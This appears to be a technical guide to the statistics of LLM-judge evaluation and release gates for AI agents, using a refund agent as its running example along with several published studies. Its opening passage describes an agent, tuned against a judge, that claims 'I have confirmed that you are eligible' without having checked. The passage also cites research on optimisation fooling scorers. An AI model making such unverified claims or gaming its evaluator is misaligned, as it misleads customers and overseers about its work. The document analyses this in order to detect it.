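Engineers may use a judge's verdicts to improve the agent, by hand or with an automatic optimiser. In each round, they keep the changes that reduce the number of flags. Some of these changes prevent bad refunds, but others only make bad refunds harder for the judge to recognise. For example, the agent might start writing "I have confirmed that you are eligible" in every reply, whether or not it has checked.

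Suppose the agent fails in 3% of runs before and after this tuning, but the judge's recall falls from 90% to 30%. The flag rate drops from 4.6% to 2.8%, and the corrected estimate from 3% to just under 1%. The company would wrongly conclude that the tuning had removed two thirds of the failures.

The evidence for this is mainly from research on training models. Li cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which training a model against a fixed scoring model eventually lowered true quality while the score kept rising. Li also cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Neither study involved a company revising an agent's prompt over a few releases, which would probably put less pressure on the judge.

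It is also uncertain how easily an agent's own claims mislead a judge. Li randomly varied whether judges saw the coding agent's closing message, and seeing it didn't measurably increase the share of failed fixes they accepted. But nobody had tuned those agents to get the judges to accept their work, and the judges could inspect the code.

### When the comparison has the wrong sign

Fiedler's study of exam questions shows how reusing a judge's error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both language models, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model with human labels and Gemma as a new model without them, much like a company testing a new version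 of its agent.

On biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. Mistral Large, the judge, marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Its Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, which is barely better than guessing. The table shows the estimated difference between the models (Gemma minus Qwen).

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
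| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's error rates made the comparison much worse than using no correction, and the interval did not show that the sign was wrong. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the sign right, although its interval still did not contain the true difference.

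A refund judge with a J of 0.88 wouldn't fail this badly. But successive versions of an agent often perform almost equally well, so a small bias can reverse their ranking. *GAUGE* (2026) compared judges' preferences with objective success rates for 25 agents that help simulated users. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the less successful agent in 45% of pairs whose success rates were less than 5 points apart, and in 26% of pairs less than 15 points apart. Some of these errors may not be the judge's, because the measured success rates are uncertain for such close pairs.

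### Fiedler's two diagnostics

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison: measuring J separately for each model, and calculating the difference between the two values with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the judge's accuracy differs between the models, so the same error rates shouldn't be applied to both. On biology, the difference was −0.29, with an interval of −0.46 to −0.13, which excludes zero.

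A comparison that uses shared error rates can be wrong even when the interval for the difference in J includes zero. On mathematics, the difference in J was −0.12, with an interval of −0.25 to +0.02. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but the comparison with shared error rates put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs rather than as a test that a comparison can pass.

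J can also stay the same when the false positive rate rises, which is the change that matters most for rare failures. If the refund judge's recall rose from 90% to 91% and its false positive rate from 2% to 3%, J would stay at 0.88, but the estimated failure rate would double. The company should therefore compare the false positive rates directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, it would need about 3,800 labelled clean runs from each version. Both diagnostics also need labelled runs from the new agent, so the company loses some of the savings from reuse.

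### Separate error rates for each kind of run

If the judge makes more mistakes on long runs, the company could measure the judge's error rates separately on short and long runs and correct each group with its own rates. Ameur and colleagues show that this works if the judge treats runs of the same kind and outcome alike, whichever agent produced them, and if the labelled set includes both failures and clean runs of every kind the new agent produces.

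The second condition becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. The researchers divided simulated runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement covered 21% of the new agent's runs, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the qualifying groups covered 81%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the average error to about 2 points. In the refund company's data, 1% of runs are failures, so finding five failures in every group would be even harder.

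### Auditing the new agent's runs

The more reliable remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new agent's own runs and combine their labels with the judge's verdicts. This general method is called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), and PPI is closely related to the version in which every run is equally likely to be selected. Suppose the false positive rate has risen to 3% without the company knowing.

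1. The judge labels all 10,000 runs of the new agent and flags 387, made up of 90 failures and 297 false alarms.
2. Before anyone reads the runs, the company gives each one a known chance of selection, here 100% for flagged runs and 5% for passed runs.
3. A program makes the random selection, which adds about 480 passed runs to the 387 flagged ones. People label all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
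4. A statistical model predicts each run's probability of failure from the judge's verdict and other information, such as the run's length. To avoid circularity, the model that makes a run's prediction must not have used that run's own label.
5. The program corrects the predictions with the human labels and averages the results over all 10,000 runs.

If *mᵢ* is the predicted probability for run *i*, *πᵢ* its chance of selection and *yᵢ* its human label (1 for a failure, 0 for a clean run), the run contributes

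- *mᵢ* if nobody labelled it, and
- *mᵢ* + (*yᵢ* − *mᵢ*) / *πᵢ* if someone did.

Suppose a long run that the judge passed has a predicted failure probability of 0.3% and a 5% chance of being selected for human labeling. If nobody labels it, it adds 0.003 to the estimated number of failures. If someone labels it clean, it adds 0.003 − 0.003/0.05, or −0.057. If someone finds a failure, it adds 0.003 + 0.997/0.05, or about 19.9. For a clean run, the average over the random selection is 0.95 × 0.003 − 0.05 × 0.057, which is zero. For a failure, the same calculation gives 1. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the judge and the statistical model are both wrong, provided that the human labels are correct and the selection followed the stated probabilities. Better predictions reduce the estimate's random variation but don't change its average.

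The audit covers nearly the same mix of runs as the earlier sample of all flagged runs and 500 passed ones. Its estimate is again likely to be between about 0.9% and 1.3%. The calculation doesn't use the old false positive rate, so the rise in that rate to 3% doesn't bias the result. The rise does give the company about 100 more flagged runs to read, which takes about five hours.

### What an audit costs when failures are rare

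The audit takes about 870 labels, or 43 hours of reading, and the company has to repeat it for each new version. The table compares three ways of using the same number of labels.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels alone | 0.34 points |
| AIPW, same chance for every run | 0.30 points |
| AIPW, all flagged runs and 5% of passed runs | 0.17 points |

Ameur and colleagues show that the best chance of selecting a run is proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the probability that this kind of run fails. The chance is kept between a minimum above zero and a maximum of 1. By this rule, a flagged refund run should be about 13 times as likely to be selected as a passed one. The company won't know these probabilities in advance, so the researchers suggest labelling a small random sample first and using it to set the chances for a second sample. In their simulation,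 equal chances gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the best allocation. But in the refund example, equal chances would roughly triple the variance, because most of the failures are in the small group of runs the judge flags.

If the audit finds no missed failures, then by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the passed runs could still be failures, so the agent's failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is below the company's 2% limit. If the limit were 0.2%, the company would have to label about 3,000 passed runs without finding a failure just to show that the judge had missed failures in no more than 0.1% of passed runs.

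Using a judge saves even fewer labels when comparing two versions. With 80 labelled bugs, Li found that adding the judges' verdicts to the human labels narrowed the interval for the difference between two coding agents by only 5%. The two versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge can help only on the few where they differ.

These intervals apply if the company looks at the result once, after all the labels are in. If it checks the estimate repeatedly and stops when the result looks good, it needs wider intervals.

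### When only a range is possible

Some of the new agent's runs may be unlike anything in the labelled set. Suppose 5% of all its runs involve gift cards, which the old agent couldn't refund. Without an audit, the company has no evidence of how well the judge handles these runs, so it can't tell from the verdicts alone how many are failures. If the other runs contribute an estimated 0.9 percentage points to the failure rate, after correcting for the judge's errors, the total could be anywhere from 0.9%, if no gift-card runs fail, to 5.9%, if they all do.

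Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting this range instead of assuming that the judge's usual error rates apply. In one of their simulated examples, the range for an agent's success rate was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Applying error rates from short runs to the unfamiliar runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which was below the range.

The company could narrow the range with outside evidence. For example, if payment records covered every unchecked refund that matters and showed that at most 10% of gift-card refunds went to ineligible customers, the range would shrink to between 0.9% and 1.4%. Without such evidence, the company can show that the agent is below its 2% limit only if less than about 1.1% of all runs are unfamiliar.

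Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem by itself. If three judges make independent mistakes, how often they agree is enough to work out their error rates without human labels. But judges built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. As Ameur and colleagues made the judges' mistakes more alike in a simulation, this method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while an audit of 10% of runs kept it below 1 point. Taking several verdicts from one judge doesn't help either, because a majority vote makes the judge more consistently wrong on the runs it usually gets wrong.

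### When to measure the judge again

The company should decide in advance which changes require a new measurement, and the right response depends on what has changed.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt, threshold or input format | Run the new judge on the labelled test set |
| A possible unannounced update by the provider | Rerun the judge regularly on a fixed set of labelled runs |
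| A new model, prompt or tool for the agent | Audit a random sample of the new agent's runs |
| Longer runs or new types of request | Label runs of the new kind, or report a range |
| An agent tuned on the judge's verdicts | Audit the tuned agent, including runs that the judge passed |
| A new definition of failure | Relabel the affected runs, then measure the judge again |

A sudden change in the flag rate is another reason to check whether the judge's error rates still apply, and reading some of the flagged runs can help explain the change. Suppose the flag rate rises from 2.88% to 3.87%. If the agent's failure rate has risen to 2.1%, about 49 in 100 flagged runs will be real failures. If the judge's false positive rate has risen to 3% instead, only about 23 in 100 will be. Reading 100 flagged runs takes five hours and will usually show which explanation is right.

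Reading flagged runs can't reveal a fall in recall, and the flag rate may not either. If the agent's failure rate rose from 1% to 3% while the judge's recall fell from 90% to 30% and its false positive rate stayed at 2%, the flag rate would drop from 2.88% to 2.84%. Only labelling a sample of the runs the judge passed would show that the agent had become worse.

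## When an automated score can decide a release

A flag rate can be useful on a dashboard even if nobody knows the judge's exact error rates. A release gate needs much stronger evidence, because it compares the agent's failure rate with a fixed limit.

### What a dashboard needs and what a gate needs

The refund company uses a dashboard to compare flag rates from week to week. If the judge's recall and false positive rate stay constant, the flag rate changes by Youden's J times the change in the failure rate. When bad refunds rise from 1% to 2% of runs, the refund judge's flag rate rises by 0.88 percentage points, from 2.88% to 3.76%. The company can see this rise without knowing the false positive rate, because subtracting one week's flag rate from the other's largely cancels out the false alarms.

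The company should look at the difference in percentage points rather than the relative change, because the flag rate rose by only 31% in this example even though the failure rate doubled. A rise is also easier to detect with more runs. With 10,000 runs a week, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of 0.24 points, so a rise of 0.88 points is easy to detect. With 1,000 runs a week, the standard error is 0.75 points, and the company could easily miss the same rise.

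A release gate has no second flag rate to subtract, so the judge's false alarms stay in the result. The company needs to know how many flags to expect from an agent exactly at the company's 2% limit, and how uncertain that number is. It also needs evidence that the judge's error rates apply to the new version of the agent.

### A test that puts the burden of proof on the agent

Feng and colleagues treat the release decision as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the agent's failure rate is at or above the limit. The company releases the agent only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. It can still make a mistake, either by releasing an agent that is over the limit or by blocking one that is under it. The company sets the chance of a false release in advance, here at 5%, and then tries to make false blocks as rare as possible.

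For the refund company, the test has five steps.

1. People label a small set of runs. The judge labels the same runs, and the company estimates its recall *r* and false positive rate *f*.
2. The company converts its limit *L* on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, *L*′ = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *L*. For the refund judge, this is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 3.76%.
3. It subtracts a safety margin to get the critical flag rate.
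4. The judge labels a large number of the new agent's runs.
5. The company releases the agent if its flag rate is below the critical flag rate.

With *n* judged runs, *d* labelled failures and *c* labelled clean runs, the critical flag rate is

*L*′ − 1.645 × √[*L*′(1 − *L*′)/*n* + *L*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*d* + (1 − *L*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*c*].

The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of error on one side of a normal distribution. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the flag rate, recall and the false positive rate. With fewer labels, the margin grows and the test becomes stricter.

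### The refund agent takes the test

The company has 10,000 judged runs, 50 labelled failures and 100 labelled clean runs. The judge raised 2 false alarms on the clean runs. The standard error is 1.39 points, so the margin is 2.28 points and the critical flag rate is 1.48%. The refund agent fails because its flag rate is 2.88%. A flawless agent would also fail, because the judge would still flag 2% of its runs.

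With 1,000 clean runs and 20 false alarms, the margin shrinks to 0.79 points and the critical flag rate rises to 2.97%. The agent now passes narrowly, with 288 flags against a maximum of 296. If the company repeated the test many times with new labels and new runs, it would release this agent about 57% of the time, even though the agent's true failure rate is half the limit.

If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the critical flag rate would be 3.45%, and the agent would pass more than 99.9% of the time. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those error rates the "Oracle Gap". To have an 80% chance of releasing the agent, the company would need about 2,200 labelled clean runs.

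### What small counts do to the test

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when the judge has made few mistakes. With 100 clean runs, the critical flag rate depends oddly on the number of false alarms.

| False alarms in 100 clean runs | Critical flag rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3.2% |

The refund agent passes only if the judge happens to raise at least five false alarms, which has about a 5% chance. The judge's estimated false-alarm rate is then higher than its true rate, so the test attributes more of the agent's flags to judge error. The test is overly cautious here, since an agent exactly at the 2% limit would pass only about 1% of the time, not 5%. With 1,000 clean runs, that agent would pass about 3% of the time.

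With few labelled failures, the error can make the test too lenient. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and has a true recall of 80%, but the company has only five labelled failures, about as many as a random sample of 500 runs would contain. The judge catches all five 33% of the time. The formula then sets its recall at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, and gives a critical flag rate of 1.77%. An agent at the 2% limit would have a flag rate of 1.6%, so it would usually pass. Over many repeats, the test would release this agent about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

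Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control false releases in finite samples, but their theorem gives a weaker guarantee. It allows an extra error that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled failures, clean runs and judged runs. With five failures, this error can be large. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision for rare failures or very small labelled sets, and they suggest exact intervals as a future improvement.

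The company can already build a cautious version from exact limits. It divides the 5% equally among an upper limit for the flag rate and lower limits for recall and the false positive rate, then puts all three into the Rogan-Gladen correction. With 1,000 clean runs, the limits are about 3.3%, 77% and 1.2%, and the failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. This version would block the agent that narrowly passed under the normal approximation.

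### Better ways to spend 1,000 labels

Feng and colleagues also work out when their test is better than ignoring the judge and testing the human labels alone. If people label a large random sample and the judge can label an unlimited number of runs, the judge helps only if

J² > [*L*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*p* + (1 − *L*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)] / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the agent's true failure rate. For the refund agent, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 2.28, so the judge makes the test worse. The same judge would help with more common failures. With a limit of 25% and a failure rate of 15%, the right side is only 0.40.

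Suppose the company instead labels 1,050 random runs of the new agent by hand. It can release the agent if it finds at most 13 failures. An agent that fails in 1% of runs passes this test 83% of the time, compared with 57% when the company uses the same number of labels to measure the judge.

The table compares the options, assuming 10,000 judged runs for each option that uses the judge. The flag counts assume typical results on the labelled runs.

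| Method | Human labels | Condition for release | Chance of release at a 1% failure rate | Chance of release at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with exactly known error rates | – | At most 344 flags | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| Judge, 50 failures and 100 clean runs | 150 | At most 147 flags | 5% | 1% |
| Judge, 50 failures and 1,000 clean runs | 1,050 | At most 296 flags | 57% | 3% |
| Judge with the strict threshold, same labels | 1,050 | At most 122 flags | About 95% | 3% |
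| Random sample, no judge | 1,050 | At most 13 failures | 83% | 4% |
| All flagged runs and 500 passed runs | About 790 | Upper limit for the batch below 2% | About 90% | Under 1% |

The strict threshold (70% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate) is a far better gate than the usual one, because it raises so few false alarms that uncertainty about their rate hardly matters. Requiring two judges to agree before flagging a run has a similar effect, if their mistakes differ enough. Feng and colleagues combined two judges this way for one of their data sets and got fewer false blocks than with either of two single prompts.

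The last row shows the audit described earlier. When the judge flags 288 runs and people confirm 90 failures among them, the company can release the agent if it finds at most one failure among the 500 passed runs. If it finds one, the exact upper limit on the failure rate for the whole batch is about 1.8%. The audit needs fewer labels than the random sample.

These label counts leave out the work of finding 50 failures, but the company can reuse the judge's test set for later versions if the error rates still apply.

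### How the test did on real data

Feng and colleagues tested their method on three data sets. In two of them, the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, small language models classified each text, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. In the third, a set of labelled chatbot answers called SafeRLHF, an unsafe answer from the model Alpaca-7B counted as a failure. Other language models acted as judges. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times with new samples and tried limits from 1% to 99%.

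In the reported results, false releases stayed at the intended 5%. With accurate judges, the method blocked considerably fewer good models than a test using only the small human-labelled set, but it lost this advantage when the judges were poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than this method, but no practical method matched the test with exactly known error rates.

In four samples from the tweet experiment, the judge's estimated false positive rate was 53%, 16%, 8% and 0%, even though the classifier and judge were the same each time. Each sample contained 25 human-labelled tweets. The researchers chose these samples to illustrate disagreements between the methods, so they aren't typical. In the 53% sample, the converted limit was so high that the test approved a classifier with an error rate of 41% against a limit of 30%.

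The experiments say little about rare failures. The tweet classifier's true error rate was 41%, and the main simulation used a limit of 25%.

Feng and colleagues reduced false blocks by restricting the judge's error rates to a range known in advance. The benefit was greatest with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true rates are outside the range, too many bad agents may pass the test. A company should therefore have good evidence for the range, not just the judge's reputation on other tasks.

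### Release, block or undecided

The test has only two results, so it blocks an agent that is clearly over the limit and one that the company simply hasn't tested enough. It is more useful to separate these cases. With 1,050 random labels, the company could use three outcomes:

- **Release** if people find at most 13 failures, because the failure rate is probably below 2%.
- **Block** if they find at least 30, because it is probably above 2%.
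- **Undecided** if they find between 14 and 29.

The result would be undecided about 17% of the time for an agent with a failure rate of 1%, and more than 90% of the time for one exactly at the limit. After an undecided result, the company shouldn't release the agent as normal, but it also shouldn't have engineers look for a fault that may not exist. It could collect more labels, release the agent with a person approving every refund, or keep the current version. It should choose among these before it sees the result, since a team under pressure to ship will tend to read "undecided" as "probably fine".

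The 5% chance of a false release is a convention, and the right figure depends on the loss each mistake would cause. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is over the limit. Releasing it has an expected loss of *q* times the loss from a bad release, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) times the loss from a needless delay. If a bad release causes 19 times as much loss as a needless delay, the company should release the agent only if *q* is below 1/20, or 5%. If it causes four times as much, the cutoff is 20%.

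This *q* differs from the test's 5%, which is the chance that an agent at the limit would pass. To calculate *q*, the company also needs to know how often its new versions are over the limit. A pass is much more reassuring when nine in ten new versions are within the limit than when only one in ten is.

The consequences of a wrong decision can guide the choice of test. If the company accepts a false release rate of up to 20%, it can allow 16 failures in the sample of 1,050 instead of 13. It would then fail to release an agent with a 1% failure rate only 4% of the time instead of 17%, but it would release an agent whose failure rate is at the limit 16% of the time instead of 4%. That may be reasonable if the company can quickly reverse a release and recover the money, but it would be a poor choice if the agent could make irreversible payments.

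### Comparing a new version with the current one

A company may care less about a fixed limit than about whether the new agent is worse than the current one. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, its false alarms cancel out in the comparison, as they do on a dashboard. If the judge labels 10,000 runs from each version and J is 0.88, the estimated difference in failure rates has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points.

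The company should set a margin, such as 0.5 points, and require evidence that any decline in the new version is smaller than that. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small sample rarely shows one even when the new version is worse. If the two versions are equally good, the new one would pass about 59% of the time with 10,000 runs from each, and 84% of the time with 20,000. Judging more runs helps here, unlike in the test against a fixed limit, where most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled clean runs.

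If the judge's error rates differ between the versions, the comparison can be wrong in either direction. Auditing both versions avoids this problem but takes more labels.

The company should also keep its absolute limit. If each new version may be up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the last, five releases could raise the failure rate from 1% to 3.5% without any of them failing the comparison.

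### Checking the result more than once

The tests so far assume that the company looks at the result once, after collecting a planned amount of data. In practice, people may check the estimate every day and stop when it looks good, but each check is another chance for a lucky result.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, each with up to 3,000 runs, and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits. A company that stopped at the first favourable interval could therefore be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

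The researchers recommend a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to have at least a 95% probability of all containing the true rate. In their simulation, every interval contained the true rate in 99.5% of the audits. The company can check the sequence as often as it likes and stop at any time.

The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version for the refund company, people label random runs one at a time. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.01 for each clean run and by 0.51 for each failure. If the agent fails in exactly 2% of runs, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 1, so the bets are fair. If it fails more often, the stake shrinks on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a result called Ville's inequality. The company can release the agent as soon as the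 stake reaches 20.

The stake reaches 20 after 302 runs without a failure, about twice the 149 needed by a test planned to check the results only once. Each failure takes about 68 clean runs to make up. With a true failure rate of 1%, the stake reaches 20 after about 960 runs on average, close to the 1,050 in the random sample. Some agents will take much longer, so the company still needs a limit after which it stops testing and calls the result undecided.

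Ameur and colleagues bet both for and against each possible failure rate, with several bet sizes. The interval contains every rate for which the stake has never grown implausibly large. For runs that nobody labels, they also use predictions based on the judge's verdicts. The guarantee applies only to a frozen agent and independently drawn tasks, so the company has to start again if it changes the agent partway through. By the end of the simulated audits, the confidence sequence was on average wider than the ordinary interval.

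A company that needs only a few looks could plan them in advance and divide the 5% between them, for example by allowing a 1% chance of a false release at each of five looks.

### A gate that approved 36 of 38 builds

Published accounts of real gates mostly describe simpler rules. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a multi-agent marketing assistant that was still in internal testing. Each time the developers merged new code, a program ran a set of test questions and calculated five scores.

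| Score | Required |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept the context | At least 90% |
| Response time that 95% of answers meet | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers that cite evidence where they need to | At least 80% |

The gate promoted a build if it met every requirement, held it for human review if it narrowly missed one, and rolled it back if a score fell below 70% of its target. Over four weeks and 38 runs, it promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks happened because only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence.

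The middle outcome depends on how far a score is below the target, whereas the "undecided" result above depends on how uncertain the score is. A build that passed 70% of its safety tests would only be held for review. A build that passed 97% would be promoted, however few tests there were. The largest set had 133 questions. Even if all were safety tests and 129 passed, the 95% interval would run from about 92% to 99%, so the true pass rate could be below the required 95%.

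Maiorano reports that the full gate promoted no builds with severe failures and that it would have promoted two without the evidence score. But the gate itself defined what counted as severe, so this result doesn't show whether the 36 promoted builds were good.

In a separate study, two people and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. Of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, the judge rejected 9, for faults such as inventing product features or breaking off early. The published agreement figures imply that one person rejected 6 of the 40 and the other 4. The average task success rate of 97.9% across the 38 runs therefore probably overstated how often the answers were acceptable.

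The judge accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the gate had rejected. Nine were too slow and four had gone to the wrong agent, and the judge could not see either problem in the text. Simple measurements of response time and routing were therefore better than a judge for some failures. The judge was only part of this study and never decided a release.

The task success rate also fell over the four weeks. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions, since the set grew from 59 to 133. That is plausible, but a dashboard can't show whether the agent got worse or the test got harder. Running a fixed set of questions alongside the growing one would help to tell them apart.

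### A model that missed the pass mark by 3.7 points

*Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate that Langfuse developed from its work with a large bank. In one run, Claude Sonnet answered 150 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Its numerical accuracy was 81.3%, below the required 85%, so it failed the gate.

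A score of 81.3% means 122 correct answers out of 150, with an exact 95% interval of about 74% to 87%. This range includes the required 85%, and a model with a true accuracy of 85% would score this low or lower about one time in eight. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model meets the standard. If a model must be shown to meet the standard before release, blocking it is right, but "undecided" describes the result more accurately than "failed".

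The gate's code compares the average score with the threshold and ignores the interval, so a model can also pass by luck. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would pass about half the time. A model would have to answer about 90% of the 150 questions correctly to give good evidence that its true accuracy is above 85%.

A program, not an LLM judge, produced this score by extracting the numbers from each answer and checking whether they were within 5% of the correct ones. The judge scored whether the source documents supported the answer. On a sample of ten questions, Claude Haiku got 60% on numerical accuracy but 97% from the judge. A gate that used only the judge's score would have passed a model that often got the numbers wrong.

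A complete agent must meet every requirement of the gate. The agent that analyses company filings needs 85% for accuracy, 80% from the judge, 90% for correct tool use and 100% for compliance, which means using no prohibited phrases such as "guaranteed returns". The 80% requirement applies to the judge's score without correction for the judge's errors.

The strictness of a 100% requirement depends on the number of tests. De Jesus uses ten requests to test an agent that drafts messages to clients, and seven of them tempt it to break the rules. An agent that passes all ten could still break the rules on up to 26% of such requests. With more tests, the same requirement becomes harder to meet. An agent that breaks the rules in 0.1% of runs would fail the requirement 1% of the time with ten tests and 14% of the time with 150. A company that adds tests to learn more about its agent would therefore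 block more good versions, unless it replaced the 100% requirement with a limit on the violation rate.
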